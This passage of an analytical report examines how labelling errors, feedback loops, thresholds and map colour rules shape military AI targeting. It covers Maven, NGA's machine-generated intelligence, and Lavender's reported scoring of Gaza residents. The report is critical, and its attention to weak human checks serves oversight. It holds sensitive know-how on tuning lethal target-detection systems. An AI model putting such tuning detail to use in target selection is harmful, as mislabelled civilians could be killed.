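The methods above produce labels before a system is in use, but operators can also produce them while using a deployed system. For example, the model flags a covered pickup as a "military vehicle", and the operator accepts the flag. The software stores the acceptance with the image and the class, and engineers later use it as a reference label when they train the next model.

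The label may not match what the operator meant by the click. One operator may have clicked after watching men load mortar rounds into the truck. Another may have meant only that the truck deserved a closer look. A third may have been working through a long list, like the artillery targeter whom GZERO Media (2026) describes as clicking "accept, accept, accept". Unless the software records the reason for each click, the next model learns the same thing from all three.

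An invented example shows how a doubtful class can grow. The training set starts with 1,000 covered pickups, of which 100 are labelled "military vehicle". In each round, cameras film 1,000 more, 50 of which carry weapons. Because the images don't show the load, the model in this example flags new covered pickups at the same rate as the label appears among covered pickups in its training set. Operators accept 90 per cent of the flags, and the software stores only those.

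| Round | Flagged out of 1,000 | Accepted and stored | "Military" labels among covered pickups in the training set afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | 190 of 1,090 (17%) |
| 2 | 174 | 157 | 347 of 1,247 (28%) |
| 3 | 278 | 250 | 597 of 1,497 (40%) |

The next model would flag about 399 of 1,000 covered pickups, four times as many as the first, although the number carrying weapons has not changed. Because the model is guessing, only about 14 of the 278 vehicles flagged in the third round carry weapons. An engineer who looked only at the acceptance rate would see it stay at 90 per cent.

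Storing rejections as "pickup truck" would lower the final share only from 40 per cent to 38, because there are so few of them. Storing every unflagged vehicle as "pickup truck" as well would stop the growth and leave the share at about 9 per cent, but about 45 of the 50 weapons carriers in each round would then be mislabelled as ordinary pickups in the training data.

Growth is not inevitable, because real detectors use more clues than this one and engineers can balance classes or discard doubtful examples. The most useful check is a random sample that includes vehicles the model did not flag. If analysts used other intelligence to find out what 100 covered pickups in the third round were carrying, they would expect to find weapons in about five, while the model would have flagged about 28.

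### What is known about military retraining

Public evidence shows that the NGA feeds analysts' observations back into its AI systems, but not that the agency or any other military body automatically retrains a model on detections that operators have accepted.

The NGA has similar plans. It wants to get better at turning "structured observations", which analysts enter in standard fields instead of prose, into labels, and to have analysts give models more feedback. A structured observation normally takes more thought than a click, and it can correct the model as well as confirm it. The NGA also credits Maven with generating millions of data labels, but doesn't distinguish those made by people from those made by models.

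Even so, the model influences what the analyst sees. Rear Admiral Baker, who calls the process a "virtuous data cycle", said that computer vision already helps analysts decide which images to look at, according to MeriTalk. If analysts rarely open images in which the model found nothing, they will seldom record the objects it missed, and the next model will have few examples of those objects to learn from.

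Some units also build models closer to the fighting. Defense One (2025) quoted Whitworth, then the NGA's director, as saying that they were "building their models on the ground" from what drones and hand-held sensors recorded. That suggests the units retrain models soon after observation, but it does not establish that operators' clicks supply the labels.

Pressure to automate the checking of detections is growing. Gina Hurtado, who manages ASPEN, the NGA's programme to modernise analysts' tools, said that organisations were generating far more detections than analysts could validate. She proposed a hierarchy of models, according to *Mission Focus*, an account from USGIF, an American geospatial intelligence association. Such a hierarchy could direct analysts to the hardest cases. If engineers also stored one model's approval of another's detection as a reference label, the labelling loop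 would no longer need a person to click.

### "Machine-generated" intelligence

The best-known official statement about intelligence produced without human involvement dates from June 2025. Whitworth told a technology conference in Washington that the NGA had adopted a template to mark products as "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense reported him saying that "no human hands" took part in making or distributing these products. ExecutiveGov's *NGA Adopts Standardized Disclosure for AI-Generated Intel* repeats the claim, crediting Breaking Defense. Later in 2025 Whitworth forecast that by June 2026 Maven would begin sending commanders wholly machine-generated intelligence, which may explain why people misdate the statement to 2026.

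He left the post in November 2025, and the agency's leaders have since described a more modest arrangement. In April 2026, Bredenkamp testified that analysts use computer vision to detect objects and then to "triage, exploit and disseminate intelligence". Neither that testimony nor Markham's a month earlier mentions products made without people. In May, Bredenkamp announced a plan for an "AI first organization" but also wanted every employee equipped to work with machines, according to Breaking Defense's *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (2026). The agency may not have abandoned fully automatic products, but its leaders did not claim to make them in these statements.

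Whitworth's remark was about how the agency makes and sends a product, not how the underlying model was trained. In The Cipher Brief's *Leveraging AI in No Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, he said that "it takes humans to train the machine to ensure that it's right". A fully machine-generated product can therefore still depend on thousands of decisions by annotators.

But those earlier decisions matter more if nobody examines a product before it goes out. An analyst might have noticed that a "military vehicle" was a farm pickup under a tarpaulin. Without that check, the recipient is the first person who can question the label, and may have only the finished product to judge it by.

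Recipients can at least see from the template that no analyst has looked at the product. The same mark could help engineers keep unchecked products out of the next training set, provided it stays attached when the detections move into a database. Public descriptions of the template don't mention whether it does.

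## How labelling errors pass through training and testing

When no analyst has examined a detection, the person who receives it depends on the model's training and on the tests it passed before release. Labelling errors in the training data shift the model's scores by an amount that a short formula predicts. If the test labels contain the same errors, testing may not reveal the shift.

### What a model learns from wrong labels

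Take two classes, "military" and "civilian", and a group of vehicles that look alike from above. Let p be the share of them that are really military, which is also the probability that any one of them is. Annotators label civilian vehicles "military" at a rate a, and military vehicles "civilian" at a rate b. The label "military" then goes to (1 − b) × p of the vehicles correctly and to a × (1 − p) of them wrongly. Adding the two gives:

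learned score = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p

A flexible model trained on enough examples gives a score close to this one, because it learns how often the label "military" accompanies that appearance. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a general version in which a and b can differ from one object to the next. They assume that a + b is less than 1. If a + b equals 1, p drops out of the formula and the labels carry no information about the vehicles.

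Suppose annotators mislabel 20 per cent of civilian vehicles (a = 0.20) and 5 per cent of military ones (b = 0.05). The learned score is then 0.20 + 0.75p.

| True probability that the vehicle is military | Learned score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.95 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags every vehicle whose true probability of being military is above 0.40. Vehicles just above the threshold are civilian almost six times in ten, though a commander may believe that any flagged vehicle is more likely military than not. If the two error rates were swapped, the system would flag only vehicles with a true probability above 0.60 and would miss more real targets.

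When the two rates are equal, a threshold of 0.5 still separates the vehicles correctly. Menon and colleagues show that no other threshold does. If both rates are 0.10, for example, the learned score is 0.10 + 0.80p and never exceeds 0.90. A cautious commander who raised the threshold to 0.95 would see no detections, even of unmistakable tanks.

### Why concentrated errors do more harm

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 civilian vehicles, 200 of them covered pickups, and annotators have mislabelled 100 of the 1,000 as "military". For simplicity, assume they labelled every military vehicle correctly.

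If the errors are spread evenly, a is 0.10 for every kind of vehicle. A covered pickup with a 2 per cent chance of being military then gets a score of about 0.12, far below a threshold of 0.5. If all 100 errors are among the covered pickups, a is 0.50 for them and zero for everything else. The same pickup now scores 0.51, and the system flags it. It would flag any covered pickup with a true probability above zero, because the score starts at 0.50 and rises with that probability. The overall error rate is the same in both cases, so a buyer who knows only that rate cannot tell which dataset is dangerous.

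Errors can also cluster by place or season. If annotators mistook farm traffic for supply convoys in one valley at harvest time, the model may associate the convoy label with stubble fields or soil colour. It can learn this kind of pattern only if visible features distinguish the affected images from the rest. When a careless annotator labels a random tenth of the images, no such features set them apart and the errors average out over the dataset, but if that annotator labels a whole province, the model can learn the province's higher error rate. Managers can therefore reduce the harm from some errors by dividing each region's images among several annotators, although this does not correct a bad guideline that all of them follow.

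It is optimistic to assume that label noise is evenly spread. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller had people check suspected errors in ten widely used test sets and concluded that most were systematic mislabelling rather than random mistakes.

Some systematic labelling errors do little harm. Menon and colleagues show that a model still ranks objects in the right order if annotators err most often on objects that really are borderline and some further conditions hold. Staff who worked down the list from the top would then begin with the right vehicles, even if the scores were inaccurate. The covered pickups break this order. A pickup with a 2 per cent chance of being military scores 0.51, which ranks it above a correctly labelled kind of lorry that has a 40 per cent chance and scores 0.40.

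### Correcting for known error rates

If engineers know the error rates, they can correct for them. They put the rates in a noise transition matrix, which gives the probability of each recorded label for each true class. For the first example above, it is:

| True class | Recorded as civilian | Recorded as military |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Military | 0.05 | 0.95 |

*Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) uses such a matrix to adjust training. *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) describes the two usual versions. In forward correction, the training software multiplies the model's prediction by the matrix before comparing it with the recorded label. If the model gives a vehicle a 0.40 chance of being military, the software calculates the chance that its label is "military" as 0.60 × 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.95 =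 0.50. If half of such vehicles do have that label, training leaves the model's estimate at 0.40. In backward correction, the software instead multiplies the training penalties by the inverse of the matrix, so that on average they equal the penalties that correct labels would have produced.

Both versions need the error rates, which engineers cannot work out from the noisy labels alone, as *Dual T* (2020) points out. Suppose half of the covered pickups in a dataset are labelled "military". The data would look the same whether half of the pickups really are military and every label is right, or none are and half the labels are wrong.

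Researchers often estimate labelling error rates using anchor points, which *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) defines as examples that certainly or almost certainly belong to one class. If a model trained on the noisy labels gives a civilian anchor point a 20 per cent chance of the label "military", then a, the rate at which civilian examples are mislabelled as military, is about 0.20. Anchor points are easy to find among clear photographs of buses and tanks, but a covered pickup can't serve as one because its appearance doesn't show what it is carrying. To find anchor points for covered pickups, a team would need outside evidence, such as a record of pickups that soldiers had searched soon after the camera filmed them.

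*Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) adds that the estimate requires a model that predicts the noisy labels' probabilities very accurately, which is hard with many classes or few examples. Military datasets often have both. Most methods also assume one matrix for the whole dataset, which is wrong when errors are concentrated. If engineers apply the matrix above to covered pickups whose real a is 0.50, a pickup with a 2 per cent chance of being military comes out at about 0.41, which is below the threshold of 0.5 but twenty times too high. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (2023) also warns that a large error in the matrix can significantly reduce a model's accuracy.

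When people dispute what a label means, its error rates are undefined until someone chooses a definition. Suppose analysts have labelled 100 drivers "fighter" because they move weapons between depots. All 100 labels are wrong under the ICRC's guidance but right under a sufficiently broad reading of direct participation. Searching the lorries would not settle the matter, because everyone already agrees on what the drivers were doing. Someone with the authority to choose the definition must do so before engineers can estimate a or b, and the corrected model will reflect that choice.

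### Tests that share the training errors

Engineers usually test the model on images that the same annotators labelled under the same guidelines. They would notice most of these problems if they tested it against correct labels instead. Suppose they test two models on 1,000 vehicles, 100 of which are civilian covered pickups that the guidelines classed as military.

| | Agrees with the test labels | Actually correct |
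|---|---|---|
| Model A follows the guideline on pickups and makes no other mistakes | 100% | 90% |
| Model B labels the pickups "civilian" but gets 20 other vehicles wrong | 88% | 98% |

A tester who has only the first column will choose model A. High agreement among the annotators (kappa) does not reveal the problem, because they all followed the same guideline.

Cook and Klawa put artificial labelling errors into a training set at increasing rates and tracked the resulting models' accuracy on a validation set, the labelled images that engineers use to check progress during training. Accuracy fell as the error rate rose, though not in proportion. When they put the same errors into the validation set as well, the models appeared to perform well with up to 25 per cent of the labels wrong.

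Cook and Klawa do not name the dataset or describe how they chose which labels to change, so nobody else can repeat the experiment exactly. Klawa's employer, the labelling contractor Figure Eight Federal, also benefits when customers worry about label quality. The 25 per cent figure is therefore an illustration, not a general limit. The effect itself needs little proof, since it follows arithmetically whenever a model can learn the pattern in the errors.

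Cook and Klawa's account of how labelling projects work helps explain why such errors go unnoticed. Many projects measure success by labels produced, tasks completed or cost per label. These measures reward annotators for doing the easy images first and penalise time spent on doubtful ones. Annotators hear little or nothing about where the model is failing. Managers fix the list of classes at the start and find it hard to change once labelling has begun, even if the mission changes. Often nobody checks whether further labels are still improving the model, so work continues until the money or the images run out. Cook and Klawa regard these as management decisions rather than technical limits.

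Their selective method, Adaptive Label Optimization, includes a rule for what to label and when to stop. The team labels an image only if the expected improvement in the model, divided by the cost of labelling it, exceeds a chosen minimum. The cost includes experts' time and the difficulty of the image. Suppose an expert needs ten minutes to label an obscured aircraft and one minute to label a clear airliner. If the obscured aircraft should improve the model twenty times as much, it offers twice the expected improvement per minute. When no remaining image exceeds the minimum, the team stops labelling or revises the classes.

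The rule works only if the team measures improvement correctly. If covered pickups are still labelled "military" in the validation set, correcting those labels in the training set will lower the model's score. A team following the rule could then conclude that the experts' work was worthless. The same doubt applies to Cook and Klawa's finding that a small, well-chosen part of a dataset can be enough, because the comparison they show uses validation accuracy, the measure they warn about. The method needs an independently checked test set.

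### Errors in public test sets

Northcutt and colleagues found labelling errors in ten of the most used test sets for images, text and audio. Researchers had tended to assume that test labels were correct. Software compared each label with a model's predictions and flagged likely errors, which five online workers then reviewed. A label counted as an error if fewer than three of them agreed with it. Error rates averaged at least 3.3 per cent and ranged from 0.15 per cent for handwritten digits to about 10 per cent for a large collection of sketches.

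These figures are minimums, because the workers saw only what the software had flagged. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs, the first estimate of the error rate was 6 per cent. When experts also reviewed a sample of unflagged images, they judged 16 per cent of those labels wrong, which raised the estimate for the whole set to nearly 20 per cent.

When Northcutt and colleagues corrected the labels, the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models hardly changed. On the mislabelled images alone, however, the model that agreed best with the wrong labels fell from first place to 29th when scored against the corrected ones, and the model in last place rose to first. Some reversal is inevitable on such a subset, because a model that gives the wrong label can't also give the right one. But larger models tended to reproduce more of the annotators' mistakes. All these models are now old, and the result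 does not show that a small model would be the better choice today.

A more recent audit covers object detection, which is closer to military work. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, had annotators relabel four public datasets, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. The new labels contained 40 per cent more objects than the old ones for COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, and 60 per cent more for KITTI, a set of street scenes for self-driving research. Missing objects were the most common fault in all four datasets, while wrong classes affected less than 3 per cent of objects in each. Some of the additions do not correct mistakes, because KITTI's makers had deliberately marked some areas to be ignored.

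Most of the missing objects were small. When Penquitt and colleagues counted only objects at least 40 pixels high on which annotators largely agreed, the number missing from KITTI fell from 22,710 to 961. The pickup in an xView image is about eighteen pixels long, well below that size.

On KITTI, the new labels lowered the score of a detector trained on the original labels from 74.7 to 26.7 out of 100. Grounding DINO, which finds objects described in text and had not been trained on KITTI, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 and overtook it. Penquitt and colleagues think that Grounding DINO had been losing points for finding real objects that nobody had labelled, and that the other detector had adapted to the original dataset. They describe rankings as largely stable across the four datasets, but a buyer choosing between these two detectors by their KITTI scores would have chosen differently with the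 new labels.

They also tested software that searches for labelling errors automatically. On COCO, the simplest method worked best. It listed the detections that matched no label, starting with those that had the highest confidence scores. At its best setting it found 51 per cent of the errors, and 38 per cent of the detections it listed were real errors. Three other, more complex methods, which earlier researchers had tested mainly on artificial errors, found about a third of the errors or fewer. Such software can help reviewers decide where to look first, but it cannot show that a dataset is sound.

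### Labelling a test set separately

The remedy for shared errors is a test set labelled by different people who don't see the original labels or the model's output, because a suggested class can sway them, as it can in pre-labelling. Penquitt and colleagues found that showing annotators a proposed class for kitchen objects made them more likely to choose it, by an average of 17 percentage points, but found no such effect for KITTI's street scenes.

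New labellers need to start from the definition that the responsible authority approved, because if they inherit the old team's guidelines, they will repeat its errors even if they work independently. Where possible, they also need better evidence than the first team had, such as sharper images or reports from the ground.

The same people can audit a random sample of the existing labels. Suppose they check 300 labels and find no errors. If the true error rate were 1 per cent, the chance of drawing 300 correct labels would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The auditors can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is no more than about 1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a sample with no errors is 3 divided by the sample size. If the auditors found three errors among the 300, the limit would be about 2.6 per cent.

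The result applies to the dataset as a whole and is weak evidence about rare classes. A class that makes up 2 per cent of the data will have about six examples in the sample. Even if 39 per cent of that class's labels were wrong, there would be about a one in twenty chance that all six sampled labels were correct. Missile launchers may well be rarer than this, and they are among the objects a commander most wants to identify correctly.

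Auditors therefore need to sample by class. Checking 300 labels in each of xView's 60 classes would mean 18,000 labels. The experts who reviewed ImageNet for Northcutt and colleagues took an average of 67 seconds per image, and at that speed the work would take 335 hours. Checking 60 labels per class would take 67 hours, but if a class's sample contained no errors, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. A sensible compromise is to check 300 labels in the few classes that could lead to an attack and fewer in classes such as "railcar".

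To estimate the error rate for the whole dataset from such an audit, engineers have to weight each class's error rate by its share of the data. If 1 per cent of the labels are wrong in classes that make up 98 per cent of the data, and 30 per cent are wrong in the remaining class, the overall error rate is about 1.6 per cent, so auditors should also report the rate for each class.

A sample of labels also can't reveal objects that nobody labelled, which were the main fault Penquitt and colleagues found. To measure omissions, auditors have to pick random areas of imagery and mark every object themselves. With video, they should sample separate scenes rather than individual frames. Three hundred frames of the same truck provide hardly more evidence than one, because they may all share one annotator's decision.

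Independent labels are expensive, and the analysts best able to provide them have other work. Northcutt and colleagues suggest prioritising the test labels if a team cannot afford good labels for all its data. A model may perform acceptably despite some errors in its training data, but engineers need a sound test to know whether it does. Even the ImageNet experts initially agreed on only 77 per cent of the images and settled the rest through discussion. Where experts disagree because they read a label's definition differently, engineers can score the model separately under each reading.

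### New terrain, weather and decoys

Correct labels don't prepare a model for conditions missing from its training data. Engineers can distinguish this problem from labelling errors by changing one thing at a time. If the score recovers when independent annotators relabel the test images, the test labels were at fault. If it recovers after engineers correct the training labels and retrain the model, the training labels were at fault. If both sets of labels are sound and the model still fails in a new region, it probably needs training images from that region.

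A dataset for detecting landmines shows how easily people can confuse these causes. Its makers filmed replicas of two types of mine in Italy for training and in the United States as a test on unfamiliar ground. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) checked all 33,771 images. In the Italian training images alone, they added 3,134 label boxes and removed 1,930. Some mines had no box, and some boxes remained in the video after the mine had left the frame. Correcting the labels raised one family of detectors' scores on the Italian test images by 15 to 20 percentage points.

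The American labels had a different fault. The code numbers for the two types of mine were reversed, so a detector lost points for identifying a mine correctly. When Lekhak and colleagues corrected the numbers and rescored the same predictions, the average result rose by about 25 points. Anyone who had seen only the original scores could have blamed the American terrain for those lost points.

After the corrections, the best score among 35 detectors was still lower on the American images (0.799 out of 1) than on the Italian test images (0.908). The best detector on the American images was a different one, and it found only about two thirds of the mines. The most likely explanation is missing data, since all the training images came from Italy and the American ones also differed in slope, vegetation and the mines' size and colour. An engineer who chose a detector by its Italian results would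 not have picked the best one for the American site. Lekhak and colleagues also cite earlier drone tests by Baur and colleagues, in which accuracy fell from 99.3 per cent on a partly separate test set to 71.5 per cent on a completely separate one.

Evidence from military footage supports this. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested publicly available detectors on unpublished video of people and vehicles, including T-72 tanks, from a European defence project. The video was filmed from the air in France, with some rain, and from the ground in snowy Norway. None of the detectors had been trained on military footage, and the best scored about 29 out of 100, although they only had to distinguish people from vehicles. Further training on drone footage of Chinese cities raised one detector's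 score on the aerial video from 17.5 to 27.1 but lowered its score on the ground video from 26.9 to 18.9. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that military systems still need military training data. The results don't show how fielded systems perform, since the developers of those systems presumably have such data. They also don't isolate the effect of snow, because all the snowy footage was filmed from the ground.

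Some of the low scores came from a labelling convention. The annotators had included the gun barrel in the box round a tank, while detectors trained on civilian vehicles drew the box round the hull. A T-72's hull is about seven metres long, but the tank measures about nine and a half metres with its gun pointing forward. The two boxes could therefore overlap by only about 73 per cent, which would count as a miss under a strict rule requiring 75, even though the detector had found the tank. Liezenga and colleagues question whether such a difference matters in operations.

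Detectors trained on aerial images also do worse in unfamiliar regions, according to *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), which has co-authors at the US Army Research Laboratory. The paper attributes this to differences in road networks, vehicle types, lighting, resolution and camera angle. Adding generated images and labels improved results by 4 to 23 per cent over training on the original region alone. The researchers did not correct old labels, so the improvement suggests that missing data caused part of the loss. Infrared cameras help at night but do not remove the problem. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes substantial differences within and between infrared drone datasets, including in weather, place and time of day.

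There is less evidence about deliberate deception. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, warn that a target-recognition system may work in clear weather but fail in fog or against camouflage, but they give no measurements. Liezenga, Lekhak and their colleagues don't report test results for decoys either. An inflatable T-72 can cause a labelling error if an annotator records it as a tank, and it can expose a gap in the training data if the model wasn't trained on one. If the decoy looks identical to a tank in the available images, neither better labels nor more images of the same kind will help, and the system needs a different sensor or a report from the ground.

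Browne and Bailey argue that the Pentagon's technology readiness scale does not catch such weaknesses. The scale runs from 1 to 9, and a system can reach level 7 through a prototype demonstration in an operational environment. That demonstration might take place on one clear day, over terrain like that in the training images. Browne and Bailey propose a separate assessment of whether the training and test data are accurate, varied and extensive enough for the mission. For the covered pickup, assessors would ask how many such vehicles the test set contains, where and when they were filmed, and how anyone established what they were carrying.

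## From model score to target: thresholds, screens and the scoring of people

Once a model has passed its tests, the score threshold determines which of its detections reach a commander's staff. Changing the threshold takes seconds but can alter what the staff see as much as months of relabelling would. In this invented example, a region contains 10,000 vehicles, 100 of them rocket launchers.

| Threshold | Launchers shown | Other vehicles shown | Share of detections that are launchers |
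|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 65 | 50 | 57% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 400 | 18% |

The model and its training labels are the same in every row. At a threshold of 0.9, most detections are correct, but staff miss at least half of the launchers. At 0.5, they see most of the launchers, but more than four in five detections are wrong. An artillery crew under fire would not have time to sort through 485 detections, though analysts with a free afternoon could.

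The right threshold also depends on what a mistake would hit. In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, the journalist Katrina Manson relays an argument from people involved in American planning. They told her that in a war at sea, civilian ships would have had time to leave a declared area, so the military could accept an algorithm that detects a ship but can't identify it. In a city, the same tolerance would endanger residents. Public accounts of Maven do not give its thresholds or identify who may change them.

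A threshold can also make detections unstable. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson described Maven's first users, a special operations team in Somalia. The software judged each frame of video separately, so its markers flickered. The analysts found the flickering distracting and soon stopped using the software. With a threshold of 0.5, a truck that scored 0.52, 0.48 and 0.55 in successive frames would appear, vanish and reappear. Developers can steady the marker by averaging scores over several frames, but the operator then no longer sees that the scores were crossing the threshold.

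### From class to colour

Maven's map outlined potential targets in yellow and outlined friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike zones in blue, according to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting from 2024. CSIS describes similar yellow boxes around potential targets in live drone and satellite feeds.

To draw such a map, the software needs a rule that gives each class a colour. This rule can undo the caution of the people who wrote the schema. They might create the class "truck with covered load" to leave the truck's status open, and a programmer might later add it to the classes outlined in yellow. The operator would then see a potential target, although no annotator had called it one. The public descriptions of Maven don't list the classes it outlines in yellow or specify whether the operator sees the score. Without the score, a detection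 at 0.51 looks the same as one at 0.99.

An operator who is used to seeing schools outlined in blue may assume that a building without an outline has no protection, when the outline is missing only because nobody has recorded the building as a school.

Even the shape of the marker matters. Manson told Hendrix that Maven's team had to choose between an open box and a solid blob, and that the blob could hide whether a person was carrying a weapon or something else on his shoulder.

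According to CSIS, a user can use the same screen to select a detection, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order an attack and watch the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. That was slow and made copying errors more likely, but it may also have given more people a chance to notice a wrong label.

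### Maven's accuracy and pace

The few published accuracy figures for Maven are old and measure different things. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book on the programme, reports that more than half of Maven's detections in Somalia were wrong. In a later test, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent, according to the summary of Bloomberg's reporting, which does not give the threshold or the number of false alarms. In the launcher example, a single model finds anywhere from 45 to 85 per cent of the launchers depending on its threshold, so the 60 per cent figure is hard to interpret by itself.

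Test conditions matter too. According to the same summary, Maven's training data consisted largely of desert scenes, and its success rate fell elsewhere. Manson told Bateman that when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the algorithms were not adapted to snow or tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images and had companies retrain the models overnight, using the long column of Russian tanks heading for Kyiv. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that soldiers also noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and worked with its developers to improve it. These episodes show that users can find and repair gaps in the training data, at least when they have time and access to developers.

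More recent claims are less specific. The NGA credits Maven with telling an object from a non-object "with high accuracy", which is an easier task than telling a launcher from a truck.

An NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding large language models had raised it to 5,000. Manson gives these figures in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) instead presents 1,000 and 5,000 as the number of targets the system can process, which is a different measure because staff may process a target and then reject it. CSIS reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran with Maven's help, though Manson cautioned in her interview with Hendrix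 that AI does not necessarily explain that pace.

Probasco found that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with about 20 people, could match an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. The Army wants units to make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them. Breaking Defense reported that Vice Admiral Whitworth, then the NGA's director, repeated this goal in May 2025 and called for the decisions to be "high-quality".

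If a cell of 20 people made 1,000 decisions in an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, or 36 seconds from each of two people. Many decisions would be easy, leaving more time for the others. Still, 72 seconds is enough time to re-examine a picture of a covered pickup but not to investigate what is under the tarpaulin.

### "Accept, accept, accept"

The artillery targeter whom Manson interviewed was sceptical of Maven at first. He later changed his mind and clicked "accept" again and again as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them, according to GZERO Media. This is one man's experience, and the accounts of it don't give the number of wrong detections. If nearly all the detections were right, accepting them quickly did little harm.

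If 2 per cent of detections are wrong, an operator has about a 36 per cent chance of seeing 50 correct ones in a row (0.98 to the power of 50). After such a run, careful checking feels like wasted effort. But an operator who has stopped noticing mistakes will also remember an unbroken run of correct detections, even if some of them were wrong.

In CSIS's description, users validate the labels that AI has proposed, and ordering an attack is a separate, later step. But once a user accepts a label such as "military vehicle", colleagues may treat it as verified by a person, even if that person spent only a second on it.

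Manson told Hendrix that Maven's developers counted six points in a decision cycle where people were involved. The Maven Smart System was replacing people with computers at three of these points and turning a person into a supervisor at another. Commanders still made the final decision when she reported on this in 2023 and 2024. With fewer people involved earlier in the cycle, each remaining check matters more.

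The software can also find what people miss. During a raid in Somalia, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Some of Maven's supporters told Manson that it could improve accountability because it tags every piece of data, so investigators could trace a decision afterwards. To find out whether operators are still checking its output, a unit could mix known false detections into an exercise and count how many the operators reject.

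### How Lavender reportedly scored people

The most detailed account of systems that score people is +972 Magazine's investigation *‘Lavender’* (2024), published that April with the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call. The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets in Gaza. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) used the same testimony, so it does not independently confirm the account.

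According to these officers, Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, built Lavender to find members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Engineers trained it on data about known members. It then searched surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents for similar characteristics and gave almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100. People with high ratings became potential targets. A 2021 book by the unit's commander describes a similar machine and lists characteristics that could raise a rating, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

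Four of the six officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people. According to the Guardian, American and Israeli officials had estimated before the war that Hamas's military wing had 25,000 to 30,000 members. The 37,000 also included suspected members of Islamic Jihad, and the earlier estimates were rough, so the gap does not prove that thousands of people were wrongly marked.

A senior officer, identified only as B., said the numbers "changed all the time" depending on what counted as a Hamas operative. When the definition was broad, the machine flagged police officers and civil defence workers, who he said helped Hamas govern but did not really endanger soldiers. He also said that officers attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets. Broadening the definition adds kinds of people whom the army had previously excluded, while lowering the threshold adds people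 with lower scores. The total of 37,000 does not show how much each change contributed.

The claim about training data comes from one officer, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender. He said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers and other employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry in the training data. Because the model learned from these people's communications, he argued, it became more likely to pick out other civilians with similar patterns. The Guardian notes that the testimony lacks details about the kinds of data the team used and how the program reached its conclusions.

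About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found it right in 90 per cent of cases. According to the sources, the army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence, and the only remaining check on the identity of suspected junior members was that the target was a man. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, and that it did not take long to tell whether a voice was male. This check could not detect when a civilian man had been given a militant's phone, which B. said caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

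Other software linked people to their family homes and alerted officers when those people came home. Two of the sources said that in the first weeks the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior member. A strike based on a mistaken label could therefore kill a whole household.

The officers' accounts differ on timing. One said the mass bombing of junior members lasted only for the first week or two of the war, which would mean it ended at about the time the army approved Lavender's lists. Another said the tracking of everyone Lavender had marked began some weeks into the war, when ground forces entered Gaza. It therefore remains uncertain how many people Israel attacked because of Lavender, which reportedly marked 37,000.

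### Israel's denial and what has been established since

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputes the central claims. In its full reply to the Guardian, it denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. The IDF said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law and in its own stricter rules. It also said that commanders assess expected civilian harm separately for each strike, and denied having a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes. UPI (2024) reported that a few days later, on 7 April, the military spokesman Nadav Shoshani publicly defended using Lavender to analyse information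 about alleged Hamas targets.

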